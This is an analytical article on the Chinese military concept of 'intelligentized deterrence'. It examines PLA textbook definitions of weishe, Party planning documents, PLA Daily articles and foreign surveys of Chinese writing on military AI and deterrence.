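# "Intelligentized deterrence" (智能化威慑) in Chinese military writing

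## What do Chinese military writers mean by "deterrence" and by "intelligentized"?

Some Chinese military writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) and unmanned systems create a new form of deterrence alongside nuclear and conventional deterrence. They call it 智能化威慑, "intelligentized deterrence", which some translators render as "intelligent deterrence" or "smart deterrence". An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no crew on board, controlled remotely or by its own software. The idea is part of a wider discussion in and around the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, about how AI will affect war.

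The Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence", weishe (威慑), has a wider meaning than the English word. "Intelligentized" is a label from the PLA's theory of how warfare develops, and the Chinese government has used it officially since 2019. The status of the combined phrase is much less certain.

### The meaning of weishe

*Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020) defines strategic weishe (deterrence) as a form of military struggle with a political aim. The chapter is from a PLA National Defense University textbook for senior officers, edited by Xiao Tianliang ("the 2020 textbook"). Under its definition, a state and its army start from real military strength, combine it with other means, and skilfully display both the strength and the resolve to use it. The display is meant to make the opponent expect consequences that outweigh any gain, or that it cannot bear, so that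 it gives way, compromises or submits. Deterrence targets the opponent's psychology, perception and decision-making, and its effect grows with the loss the opponent foresees.

Weishe, the Chinese word for deterrence, covers more than the English word usually does. The PLA National Defense University gives strategic deterrence two functions, stopping the other side from doing something and coercing it into doing something. English-language strategists usually call the first deterrence and the second compellence. Suppose a navy sends patrol drones to a disputed reef. An English-speaking strategist would call it deterrence if the drones kept a foreign survey ship from setting out, and compellence if they drove off a ship already anchored there. A Chinese strategist would call both weishe.

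For this reason, *Understanding Weishe* (Rice 2025), a Marine Corps University Press study, mostly leaves the word untranslated. Rice thinks it is closer to the American strategist Thomas Schelling's broad notion of coercion than to deterrence in the narrow sense. PLA theorists also classify military weishe as a "quasi-war" activity, a category between war and non-war operations that includes border control, no-fly zones and limited strikes.

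Chinese writers also count some uses of force as deterrence. Western theorists recognize deterrence within a war, but in ordinary Western usage deterrence has failed once the shooting starts. The Chinese textbook treats a "surgical" strike in a local war as an application of strategic deterrence, and its eight methods of deterrence include a small warning strike on a selected target. A Chinese writer who says a weapon "deters" may therefore mean that it can carry out a limited strike as a warning.

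According to the university, weishe requires strength, determination and the transmission of information. Without strength, a threat is only a bluff. Hard power includes population, the economy, technology and above all armed force, and soft power (political influence, diplomacy, cultural appeal, national cohesion) amplifies it. Determination matters because an opponent who doubts the will to fight will also doubt the force. The opponent must learn of both accurately and in time. The message should cover the punishment China can inflict, the limits of its tolerance, and what the opponent would get in return for changing course. Offering something in return is closer to compellence than to deterrence.

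Deterrence also requires both sides to reason in roughly the same way, for instance by both wanting to avoid war, a condition that theorists anywhere would recognise. The textbook concedes that deterrence seldom works against a leader who will risk everything.

Rice considers the three elements close to the classic Western formula of capability, resolve and communication. On this reading, the Chinese and Western accounts agree on how a threat works but differ on its purpose and timing. The university instead contrasts China's deterrence, which it describes as self-defensive, limited, flexible and effective, with American deterrence, which it describes as a tool of hegemony. This is political self-description, and it is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes coercing others to act.

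### The five types, and where AI appears

The 2020 textbook contains several ways of sorting deterrence: offensive or defensive, comprehensive or local, by the balance of strength, by the means. For China's own needs the university picks out five types:

- Nuclear deterrence threatens nuclear use or a nuclear counterattack. The weapons are so destructive that a government can hardly use them, and a nuclear rival can retaliate, so the threat loses some of its credibility.
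- Conventional deterrence has gained in importance with modern precision weapons, because a government can control it better and runs less risk.
- Space deterrence relies on military power in space, including the ability to jam, damage or destroy space systems.
- Information deterrence threatens the networks behind electricity, finance, transport and the armed forces. The victim may find it hard to tell where an attack came from.
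- People's war deterrence confronts an invader with the prospect of fighting a whole mobilised population.

The university says that the types of deterrence expand as science and technology develop, and gives space and information as examples. Rice's history of the concept fits this. Under Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, weishe meant preparation for war, nuclear weapons and people's war. Jiang Zemin raised it to the strategic level and called for a credible conventional component. Space and information were added in the period that began late in Hu Jintao's rule and continued under Xi Jinping.

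The chapter mentions AI by name only once, in its discussion of people's war, where it says that information technology and AI have given this type of deterrence new vigour and more varied forms. The phrase "intelligentized conditions" appears twice as background, first in the passage on space and again in a remark about the media that can carry a deterrent message. The chapter mentions drones only as jammers.

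The English translation can mislead readers searching it for further references. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, publishes it alongside the Chinese. One line mentions special types of deterrence related to "national and military intelligence", but the Chinese phrase (国情军情) means national and military conditions and has nothing to do with AI. "Spatial deterrence" in the same translation means deterrence in outer space.

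In 2020 this textbook did not treat intelligentized deterrence as a separate type, though it did not reject the idea either. A writer who wants to add a sixth type could cite the textbook's remark about technology. The new type would not need to be fully distinct, because the university admits that its five types overlap and claims only that they are relatively independent in use. But the university had not made this argument itself.

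Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, goes much further and says the book marks a change in doctrine that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Mayer quotes almost nothing from the Chinese text as evidence. The chapter on deterrence does not support this reading, though other chapters might.

### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists divide the history of war into stages according to the leading technology of each age. Iida reconstructs this scheme from Chinese sources in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a 2022 study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In mechanized warfare, armies win with materials and energy, in the form of tanks, ships, aircraft and enough firepower to destroy the enemy physically. In informatized warfare (信息化战争), information becomes decisive. Networks link the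 services in joint operations, and non-physical means such as cyberattacks can paralyse the enemy's command.

The theorists expect intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) to be the next stage of warfare. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University defined it in 2018 as a form of war that rests mainly on AI technologies and methods. Li Minghai, of the same university, describes it more elaborately as war in which intelligentized weapons fight across land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum, cyberspace and the "cognitive domain", meaning the minds of leaders and commanders. As Iida reads this literature, people and machines make decisions jointly, unmanned systems do most of the fighting at the front, and humans withdraw to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns.

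Few of these writers want to hand every decision to AI. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science would give AI the central role in fast tactical work such as air and missile defence, and let it do part of the campaign planning. At the strategic level, they want people to keep firm control over when fighting starts and stops, and over weapons that can kill on a large scale. Strategic deterrence would presumably stay under human control, though the passage Iida summarises does not discuss it.

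China's 2015 defence white paper stated that "the form of war is accelerating its evolution to informatization" (Iida's translation) and made "informatized local wars" the basis of military preparation. The 2019 white paper added the next stage, stating in the official English version that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

The Chinese wording differs slightly from the official English translation. Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, compares the two in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The English describes the change as "on the horizon", while the Chinese uses 初现端倪, roughly "the first signs have appeared", which makes it sound nearer. Dahm also reads the first half of the Chinese sentence as describing an evolution within informatized warfare, rather than towards it as in the English. The grammar hardly supports that reading, because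 向…演变 means "evolve towards".

Dahm's comparison with the 2002 white paper is more useful. In that paper the government described war as moving toward informatization. Military writers then argued for years about what that meant, and the PLA's theory of informatized warfare came out of those arguments. Dahm sees the 2019 sentence as the start of a similar debate. If that is right, we should expect proposals such as intelligentized deterrence at this stage, and many of them will presumably not be adopted.

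The theorists disagree about how far intelligentization departs from informatization. Li Shijiang's group expects another military revolution, comparable to the arrival of gunpowder or the steam engine. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, sees AI as the continuation of informatization. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's infantry college, consider intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, takes a middle position. He sees continuity because AI is a kind of information technology, but thinks it could still transform war if it develops far enough. Iida regards roughly this view as the common ground of the debate.

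The disagreement affects whether deterrence by AI counts as a separate type. If intelligentized warfare is a higher level of informatized warfare, deterrence by AI may just be the textbook's information and conventional deterrence with better software. A separate type would be easier to defend if intelligentized warfare were a real break from informatized warfare.

### Official wording since 2022

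The Party leadership gave the PLA several tasks in one sentence of its work report to the 20th Congress in October 2022. In Rice's translation, the PLA was to build a "strong strategic weishe force system", raise the share of "new domain and new quality combat forces", speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", and coordinate its network information systems. Deterrence and unmanned forces are separate items in this list.

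Three years later the wording had shifted somewhat. The *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*, from October 2025, set out the Party's guidance for the 2026–30 national plan. They now give deterrence its own sentence and a stated purpose, saying that China should strengthen its strategic deterrence forces "to ensure global strategic balance and stability". Strategic stability normally means that nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. The phrase therefore suggests that the sentence refers mainly to nuclear forces, although this inference rests on vocabulary alone.

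Two sentences later, the CPC Central Committee turns to unmanned, intelligent forces and adds that the PLA is also to develop the means to counter them. It then names a broader goal, translated in the official English version as "an intelligent military system". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it as "intelligentized military system", which is better for following the concept because the Chinese adjective is 智能化, the same one as in "intelligentized warfare".

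China's legislature kept this language almost unchanged in the plan's outline. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) reports that the legislature adopted the outline at the close of its session of 5 to 12 March 2026. The Chinese text, *China 15th Five Year Plan* (National People's Congress, 2026), lists the forces in the same order, with deterrence forces first, in their own sentence, then new-domain forces, then unmanned and intelligent forces with the means to counter them. Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, keeps that order. The term 智能化威慑 does not appear in either of the two chapters on defence.

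*New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (Tang, 2026) compares the defence sections of the five-year plans under Xi Jinping. Unmanned and intelligent warfare and the intelligentized military system are new in the latest plan, while strategic deterrence carries over from earlier ones. So between 2022 and 2026 the leadership said more about intelligent forces but did not make them part of the deterrent.

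However, the order of a list is limited evidence. CSET's translators say "new-domain new-quality combat forces" refers to capabilities such as AI-powered drones, network warfare and counter-space weapons. The last two correspond to information and space deterrence, which the 2020 textbook fully recognises, but the planners still list these forces separately from the strategic deterrence forces. A separate entry in the plan is therefore compatible with a deterrent role but doesn't establish one.

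### How much authority each kind of text has

Chinese writing on these subjects ranges from orders of the Party leadership to the opinions of individual engineers. A rough ranking, from the most to the least authoritative, looks like this:

| Kind of text | Example | What a reader can take from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party documents, and the state plans that carry them out | 2022 Congress report; 2025 recommendations; 2026 plan | Priorities set for the PLA |
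| Defence white papers | 2015 and 2019 papers | The government's public assessment of how war is changing |
| Military textbooks | The 2020 textbook | What senior officers study |
| Signed articles in the military press | Li Shijiang and colleagues, 2018 | Views that the PLA admits to its internal debate |
| Journal papers by civilian scholars and engineers | Wang Li, 2017 | The view of the writer |

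Party documents rank first because the PLA is the Party's army, and the CPC Central Committee insists on the Party's "absolute leadership" over it. These documents are very brief, and a single clause may cover a whole programme. White papers are more detailed, but the government writes them partly for foreign readers and publishes them in English as well as Chinese. A textbook contains definitions and reasoning that the other two lack, but it is teaching material, and the PLA does not publish the combat regulations that would show how much of it has become binding.

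Signed articles are the hardest sources to interpret. Many appear in PLA Daily (解放军报), the PLA's official newspaper, so foreign readers easily mistake them for policy, but their writers often contradict one another. Dahm calls such articles "far from authoritative guidance", while noting that publication in official media implies the military establishment's tacit endorsement. The distinction between commentary and official guidance is easy to blur, and in the next paragraph Dahm refers to "authoritative commentaries" in the same official media.

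Ideas may start to move between these levels in a more orderly way. New regulations on military theory work took effect on 1 March 2026, and Tang reports that they set out guiding principles, annual plans and organisational procedures for developing theory. An idea that only individual authors now support could in principle reach a textbook or a Party document through this process, and its inclusion there would be much better evidence of official acceptance than another signed article.

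## How are AI and unmanned systems supposed to deter?

The most explicit Chinese proposal for deterrence by AI comes from a civilian, Ni Yongjie, deputy director of the Shanghai Institute of Taiwan Studies. Ni urged the PLA to use AI to deter both the United States and supporters of Taiwanese independence, according to Amber Wang's South China Morning Post report, *Call for PLA to use AI for ‘smart deterrence’ against US*. The report dates from January 2023, since it says President Biden signed a US defence act "last month".

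Ni proposed in the journal Cross-Strait Taiwan Studies that the PLA hold blockade exercises around Taiwan. He wanted its drills to routinely cross the median line of the Taiwan Strait, approach the baseline of Taiwan's territorial waters and cut off transport. He thought the PLA could become a leader in intelligent warfare by drawing on AI, cloud computing, big data, cyber operations and unmanned equipment. He also said the PLA was already studying "smart deterrence".

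Asia Times, which drew on the Post's story, reports that Ni also wanted similar exercises in the Spratly Islands and around the Taiwan-controlled island of Dongsha. He called for economic, legal, psychological and cyber pressure on the independence camp, for example by stopping farm imports and suspending the 2010 trade agreement between the two sides. According to Asia Times, Ni described the exercises as a powerful deterrent in addition to nuclear and conventional deterrence.

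That comes close to the claim of a third kind of deterrence, but Ni's addition to the other two is a set of exercises. Neither a ban on fruit imports nor blockade drills, which navies held long before AI, require the technology. Neither outlet reports Ni explaining how AI would make the exercises more effective. His remark about the PLA is also weak evidence, because neither outlet names an officer, unit or document behind it. It suggests that people in the PLA were discussing the idea, not that the PLA had adopted it.

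Searches for 智能化威慑 and the shorter 智能威慑 found no article using either term in PLA Daily, the natural place to look for such a discussion. The searches may have missed one.

The closest match is a PLA Daily article on precision strikes from 18 March (PLA Daily, 2021). Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili write that armies value such strikes partly because a small blow can deter an enemy (小打慑敌). The character 慑 is the second half of weishe (威慑). They add that in hybrid wars and more intense conflicts, fast long-range strikes allow an army to deter while it fights (且战且慑). In their account AI helps to find the target, plan the strike and guide the weapon, but they do not present it as a deterrent in its own right. PLA Daily does not give the positions of these three writers or of the other contributors named below.

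Civilian academics write more directly about AI and deterrence, but mostly about how AI affects existing kinds of deterrence. Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University expect AI to strengthen major powers' conventional deterrence without affecting nuclear stability (*人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, roughly "The effect of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance", 2020). Huang Zhong of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies is much more pessimistic. Huang thinks states that lead in smart weapons will be more willing to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons, while states losing an intelligentized war will be tempted to use tactical ones (*智能武器*, "Smart weapons", 2020).

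Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao of Shanghai International Studies University studied AI in American military strategy in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (2024). They expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because the technology is hard to trace and spreads easily. So Chinese scholars disagree even on the direction of the effect, and none of these five lists a new, AI-based type of deterrence among their main conclusions.

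### What a threat has to change

A simple formula for how an opponent weighs gains and losses helps show what AI would have to contribute, though the PLA National Defense University does not give one.

Suppose an opponent is considering some action, such as landing troops on a disputed reef. It values the gain at B. It expects retaliation with probability p, and retaliation would cost it C. If nothing else matters to it, it acts when

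B > p × C

As an invented example, suppose the gain B is 10 and the loss from retaliation C is 40. The opponent lands the troops if it puts the chance of retaliation below 10/40, or 0.25. At 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the gain. At 0.3, the expected loss is 12, so the opponent doesn't land them.

A new weapon can also raise the cost of retaliation or lower the expected gain from the landing. With p still at 0.2, raising the cost of retaliation from 40 to 60 again gives an expected cost of 12. If the weapon instead makes the landing more likely to fail, and so cuts the expected gain from 10 to 7, an expected cost of 8 is enough to deter the opponent. Western strategists call this second method deterrence by denial, and the threat of retaliation deterrence by punishment.

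The opponent estimates all of these quantities itself, so a drone fleet it has never heard of has no deterrent effect. The starting value also matters more than the size of the change. For example, raising p from 0.05 to 0.15 triples the expected loss, from 2 to 6, but the opponent still acts.

### The proposed mechanisms

If a government can retaliate without losing pilots or sailors, an opponent has more reason to believe that it will, so p in the example goes up. This is probably the most intuitive argument for unmanned deterrence, but the PLA Daily articles make only the first half of it, that force is easier to use when no crew is at risk. *关注无人精确毁伤作战* ("Focus on unmanned precision-destruction operations"; Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng, 29 October 2026) says that commanders can boldly send unmanned platforms deep into an enemy's core defences because no crew will die. It presents this as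 a way to win a battle and does not add that an enemy who knows this will be less likely to start one.

In a PLA Daily article of 21 July 2021 on drone and counter-drone warfare, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong note that unmanned systems reduce an army's own casualties. They also think that the side using drones keeps the initiative, while the side that acts against the drones easily escalates the war and suffers larger political and diplomatic effects. If they are right, a state could use drones to press a rival that hesitates to shoot them down. Weishe would cover this kind of coercion, though Yang and Gao discuss the drone user's advantage only as a feature of combat.

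The second mechanism is to field large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Yang and Gao compare an American Predator drone, at about $3 million, with an F-22 fighter, at about $123 million plus its pilot. They add that a defender often needs radars, interceptors and jammers from several services to stop an unmanned attack, at far greater cost than the attacker's. Wang Jun and Yan want the PLA to exploit this by adapting commercial technology, stripping designs down to reconnaissance, jamming and strike, and building in quantity with modular parts and 3D printing. Commanders would then accept losses to get through the defences.

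Large numbers of unmanned systems could raise C by making retaliation more destructive, or lower B by making an invasion harder. The PLA Daily writers claim neither. Jia and Wang Dong come closer when they argue that AI strengthens conventional deterrence. In their argument, cheaper unmanned units make it possible to build decentralised networks, which fight and survive damage better than older structures.

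Faster decisions are the next step in Jia and Wang Dong's argument. AI speeds up the cycle in which an army observes, assesses, decides and acts. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu put figures on this cycle in PLA Daily (2021), in an article of 18 May 2021:

| War | Length of the cycle |
| --- | --- |
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
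| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | almost real time, for drones that both find and strike |

The series mixes quite different wars and tasks, so it is better read as an illustration than as a measured trend. Li and colleagues use it to warn commanders that they will have less time to seize opportunities in battle.

Speed might still help deterrence. The university's advice is to make a threat while the opponent is still weighing its options, and an army that notices preparations early and reacts at once has a better chance of doing so. This is an inference, because the university's textbook does not mention AI in its advice on timing. A contributor to PLA Daily saw mainly danger in speed, arguing on 7 May 2020 that AI leaves an opponent less time to react, which makes both sides more tempted to strike first and weakens strategic stability.

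A PLA Daily article by Hao Fei and colleagues states the deterrent purpose outright only for precise strikes on key targets. In the long-range version of these strikes, many unmanned sensors feed a system that identifies a target and predicts its movements. People decide whether, when and how to strike. Software then matches the target with the best-placed weapon, perhaps a hypersonic missile or a drone already in the air. In another version, small robots wait in hiding near the target. The writers mention deterrence when praising precision strikes in general and again when describing the long-range version, but not when describing the hidden robots.

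The reasoning is that a state can punish a selected headquarters or leader without starting a general offensive, so the threat is more believable than a threat of all-out war. Wang Jun and Yan also propose striking command centres, air-defence nodes and the enemy's war potential, but their aim is to paralyse an enemy China is already fighting.

The last mechanism is pressure on the opponent's judgement. Li and colleagues expect future wars to depend less on destroying troops and more on lowering morale and disrupting the enemy's decisions. Yang and Gao want sustained unmanned operations to wear down the enemy's will, and Wang Jun and Yan would add "cognitive confusion" to firepower and jamming. All of them are writing about war, but weishe also works on the opponent's mind, so this mechanism applies to deterrence more easily than the others do. Ni also listed psychological and cyber tools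 among his means of deterring the independence camp.

### The textbook's eight methods

The university lists eight methods of deterrence. AI is not one of them, but unmanned systems could play a part in nearly all eight. The last column of the table below is inference except where it cites the textbook or a named writer.

| Method | What the textbook describes | Possible use of AI or unmanned systems |
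| --- | --- | --- |
| Creating an atmosphere of war | Leaders' statements, mobilisation orders, civil-defence drills, psychological warfare | AI-written or AI-targeted messages |
| Displaying advanced weapons | Parades, weapons tests, live firing | A drone swarm in a parade or a public test |
| Holding military exercises | Open or half-hidden drills that leave the opponent guessing | Unmanned forces in blockade drills, close to Ni's proposal |
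| Adjusting deployments | Moving troops, weapons and supplies forward | Large numbers of drones based near the opponent |
| Raising readiness | A public announcement, with more patrols and reconnaissance | Long unmanned patrols |
| Carrying out information attacks | Jamming satellites, radars and data links; replacing TV programmes; attacking networks | Jamming drones that simulate massed forces (stated in the textbook) |
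| Restricting the opponent's movement | Closing sea and air zones; close patrols; pressure on shipping and air routes | Unmanned boats and aircraft that watch a closed zone |
| Carrying out warning strikes | A small attack on an isolated military or political target | An AI-aided precision strike of the kind Hao Fei and colleagues describe |

The jamming drones are meant to make an electromagnetic show of force and carry out feints, so that the opponent believes a large army is bearing down on it. The Chinese phrase is 大兵压境, literally "a great army pressing on the border", which is weakened to "military pressure" in the English translation. A few aircraft would thus have the effect of a much larger force. In terms of the example, the opponent would overestimate p, C or both.

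This task does not require AI. It is also hard to distinguish from the start of a real attack, as another case in Yang and Gao's article shows. In the Bekaa valley in 1982, Israeli drones tricked Syrian crews into switching on their radars, and anti-radiation missiles then helped destroy more than ten air-defence sites in a short time.

AI and unmanned systems also seem to fit easily into weapons displays. The university lists nuclear, precision-guided and space weapons, along with "new concept weapons", a term broad enough to include swarms. It says some displays should be public and others deliberately vague, so that the opponent has to imagine the rest. Exercises should create similar doubt about whether the troops are training or about to attack. Ni's blockade drills closely follow this pattern, which the textbook described more than two years before Amber Wang reported the drills.

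The conditions for warning strikes are tighter. The university calls for a small, carefully chosen force and an isolated target that is easy to hit and unlikely to involve civilians. It says commanders must strictly control the scale of the strike so that it does not grow into a war. It mentions missiles and air attack as options, and in some cases long-range artillery or special forces. A precise unmanned weapon might also meet these conditions, provided that people still make the decision to strike, as Hao Fei and colleagues require.

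### What PLA Daily stressed in autumn 2026

Articles about combat have some bearing on deterrence because the university does not separate the two. It tells the PLA to practise deterrence as if it were real combat and to be ready to switch to fighting at any moment. If a state's threat fails and it cannot fight, it will lose both its interests and its reputation. By this reasoning, anything that makes the PLA stronger also helps it deter, including tanks and field hospitals, so the argument gives AI no special role.

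PLA Daily's articles of October and November 2026 concentrate on fighting. One is Wang Jun and Yan's piece on unmanned strikes. Another, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (24 October), discusses the development of military intelligentization and opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies can use a technical advance, it forces them to change how they fight, often against their commanders' will.

Four days earlier, the newspaper had published Yang Lan's *把握好智能化联合作战筹划中的辩证关系* (2026), on using AI to plan joint operations. Yang wants software to process data, compare plans and adjust them within minutes or even seconds. People should set the aims, approve the final plan and make the decisions that carry major risk. Yang also warns that an enemy might exploit flaws in the algorithms, poison the training data or attack the system over a network, and that commanders may be unable to explain the advice they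 receive. The article does not mention deterrence.

Neither does Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"), a PLA Daily article that China National Radio reposted on 25 November. Zhang compares preparing for intelligentized war to an exam question that the PLA must answer before its rivals do. Most of the article is about obstacles. Some units have received new equipment but still plan and command by old habits. Advanced devices become "technological ornaments" when their data do not connect or nobody has the skills to use them. Zhang recommends hard training against a live opponent, because systems that stay in the laboratory or on display will not turn into fighting power.

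Three articles that leave out deterrence are not enough to show that the PLA has dropped the idea, especially since all three are about how to fight or prepare for war. But Zhang's complaint that some units do not yet use their equipment well does matter for the weapons displays discussed in the textbook. A parade may impress a foreign government that cannot see how well the units use their equipment, but that government's analysts can read Zhang's complaint in PLA Daily.

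## How have analysts outside China read the idea?

Foreign researchers have read hundreds of Chinese articles on military AI, mostly to learn what the PLA wants from the technology and what obstacles it faces. Their main studies do not treat intelligentized deterrence as a separate subject. When they discuss deterrence at all, they usually ask how AI affects nuclear and conventional deterrence.

News commentators have paid more attention to the term. Asia Times read Ni Yongjie's call for "smart deterrence" as a sign that China's use of AI was moving up from the tactical and operational levels to influence strategic decisions. A single journal article by a civilian is weak evidence for that reading.

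Patrick Cronin and Pinshan Lai of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describe a similar idea without using the term. According to *Beijing's Real Theory of Victory Does Not Require Firing a Shot*, a summary of their Diplomat article by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, they think China's overriding aim is to avoid fighting the United States. They see the PLA as a kind of strategic insurance, and think intelligentized warfare deters intervention by convincing adversaries that they would lose too much by resisting. But this is an interpretation of China's whole modernisation effort, including sanctions-proof supply chains and influence over global standards, and it doesn't show that the PLA has a doctrine of deterrence by AI.

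### Four surveys of Chinese writing

Four studies describe their samples in enough detail to compare them. The earliest is Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), written for CSET. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), also for CSET, examines the obstacles to military AI. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviews a year of theory articles in PLA Daily. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, covers more recent journals and news.

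| Study | Texts | Place of deterrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSET, 2020 | 58 journal articles, 2016–2020 | AI's effect on strategic stability and on deterrence between China and the United States |
| Bresnick | 59 journal articles out of 130, 2020–2022 | A search term; AI's effect on strategic stability |
| Takagi | About 370 newspaper articles from 2023, 132 of them on military AI | Not among the four main uses of AI |
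| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and news articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | Not a main theme |

The Chinese experts in CSET's 2020 sample were PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Fedasiuk found that they expected AI to help find, target and strike enemy forces, and to lower the cost of signalling or deploying force, mainly through smart munitions, drones and reconnaissance software. Signalling here means moving or displaying forces to influence a rival, so cheaper signalling is the closest these findings come to a deterrent use of AI.

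The same experts were pessimistic about deterrence itself. They most often argued that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and could reduce a country's ability to retaliate, on which nuclear deterrence depends. They worried that American AI would overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems to attack or leave it less time to respond. Their concerns included the AGM-158C, an American long-range anti-ship missile, and software that finds and exploits security holes automatically. They also noted that an enemy can fool AI systems with inputs designed to cause errors.

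Fedasiuk thinks these writers overestimated American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. He compares their fears to the Cold War "missile gap", when many Americans overestimated Soviet missile strength. Since weishe works through the opponent's perception, one can infer from his finding that American AI may have deterred some Chinese readers more than its real performance justified.

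Four years later, Bresnick found a similar mix of hope and worry. Most of the experts cited thought that emerging technologies could harm strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and by making escalation harder to control. Some feared that cyber or autonomous weapons might attack nuclear forces or their command systems. The experts still tended to favour developing the technology, because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

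Takagi sorted the articles on military AI by use. Forty discussed military decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 operations against human cognition and 10 battlefield awareness. Others dealt with training, logistics and weapons development. Takagi chose the categories and was not looking for deterrence, so some of them, particularly the one on cognition, could include articles that discuss it. Even so, the absence of a deterrence category is consistent with searches of PLA Daily, which did not find the term.

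The RAND group found that the PLA's researchers were most interested in kill chains, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. They want AI to combine information from different domains, coordinate several unmanned systems and move data faster. Their next main interest was logistics. One of the passages on deterrence that Wang and colleagues quote is about autonomous weapons weakening deterrence rather than strengthening it. In it, Shi Haiming and co-authors, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, warn that once a "hegemonic country" deploys these weapons widely, fewer things will deter it from intervening in regional conflicts.

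### The obstacles Chinese authors name

Bresnick's main subject was what Chinese authors think is holding the PLA back. Their complaints fall into seven areas:

| Area | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Trust in AI | Users cannot see how software reached its advice, and may be unable to predict or control it |
| Data | China has not fought a war for over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat |
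| Network security | Intruders could corrupt training data or alter algorithms without the PLA noticing |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors trail the best foreign ones, and decoys can deceive them |
| Communications | Jamming breaks the links to drones, and long-range links under water are very hard to maintain |
| Standards | Developers build intelligent weapons without enough common standards to make them work together |
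| Testing | Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet |

Some of the complaints are mundane. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy say the military records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it, so other units cannot use it to train their systems. Bresnick notes that the US military seems to have similar trouble with trustworthy AI, data management and secure networks. The complaints about sensors, combat data, standards and testing may be more specific to China.

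CSET's 2020 list overlaps with this one but adds that PLA personnel lacked technical literacy and security clearances, and that developers did not have enough high-end microprocessors. Wang and colleagues still found complaints about scarce data and poor AI literacy in 2024 and 2025. They also found newer worries, such as "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the explanations that an AI system offers.

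Bresnick's sample ends in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its technical judgements may be out of date. Some writers in the sample said that AI could not reason beyond mathematical calculation, which is no guide to what the models of 2026 can do. But better models do not remove the problems of paper records and a lack of combat experience.

Writings like Zhang Xicheng's complaint in PLA Daily may weaken the PLA's displays of strength, because American analysts read them and publish them in English.

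### Weapons and nuclear risk

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have mostly asked what the PLA is building and what could go wrong. Elsa Kania, then affiliated with CNAS, tried to establish a baseline in 2017, and in 2019 she testified on Chinese military AI to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Bresnick uses that testimony to list systems the PLA was reportedly developing, including jam-resistant communications, neural networks to guide missiles and hypersonic vehicles, and autonomous craft for air, land and sea.

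Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, wrote that Chinese weapons that their makers or promoters called "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on China's existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles, and that outsiders found it difficult to judge how sophisticated these weapons were. The label 智能化 is therefore poor evidence of what a weapon's software can do. Foreign governments have the same difficulty when deciding whether such weapons should deter them.

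Stokes (2024), of CNAS, told the same commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that there was still little public evidence of specific AI systems in service by early 2024. Stokes saw no meaningful level of AI-enabled autonomy in any of the PLA's lethal weapons at that point, and expected Chinese leaders to hesitate before using AI for strategic or political decisions, because the technology was immature and they insist on tight control over strategic weapons. This is another reason to doubt the reading in Asia Times.

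The PLA has since shown more in public. Its parade on 3 September 2025 included "unmanned intelligent" forces, and two weeks earlier the defence ministry, Xinhua and People's Daily all ran headlines about how intelligentized the parade forces were. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of at least some progress. Under the 2020 textbook, it would also count as a display of advanced weapons, one of the methods of deterrence. But only one of the three examples People's Daily gave of intelligentization at the parade was a type of weapon. The others were simulations for rehearsing the parade and AI for registering and monitoring equipment.

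CNAS's work on nuclear weapons treats AI as a risk to existing deterrence. CNAS (2023) described five ways military AI could undermine stability between the United States and China. In CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), Stokes, Colin Kahl and colleagues added Russia to the analysis and divided the problem into three parts: nuclear command and communications, the structure of the nuclear balance, and the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional weapons with nuclear risks. They argue that the danger in a given case depends on the role of humans, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

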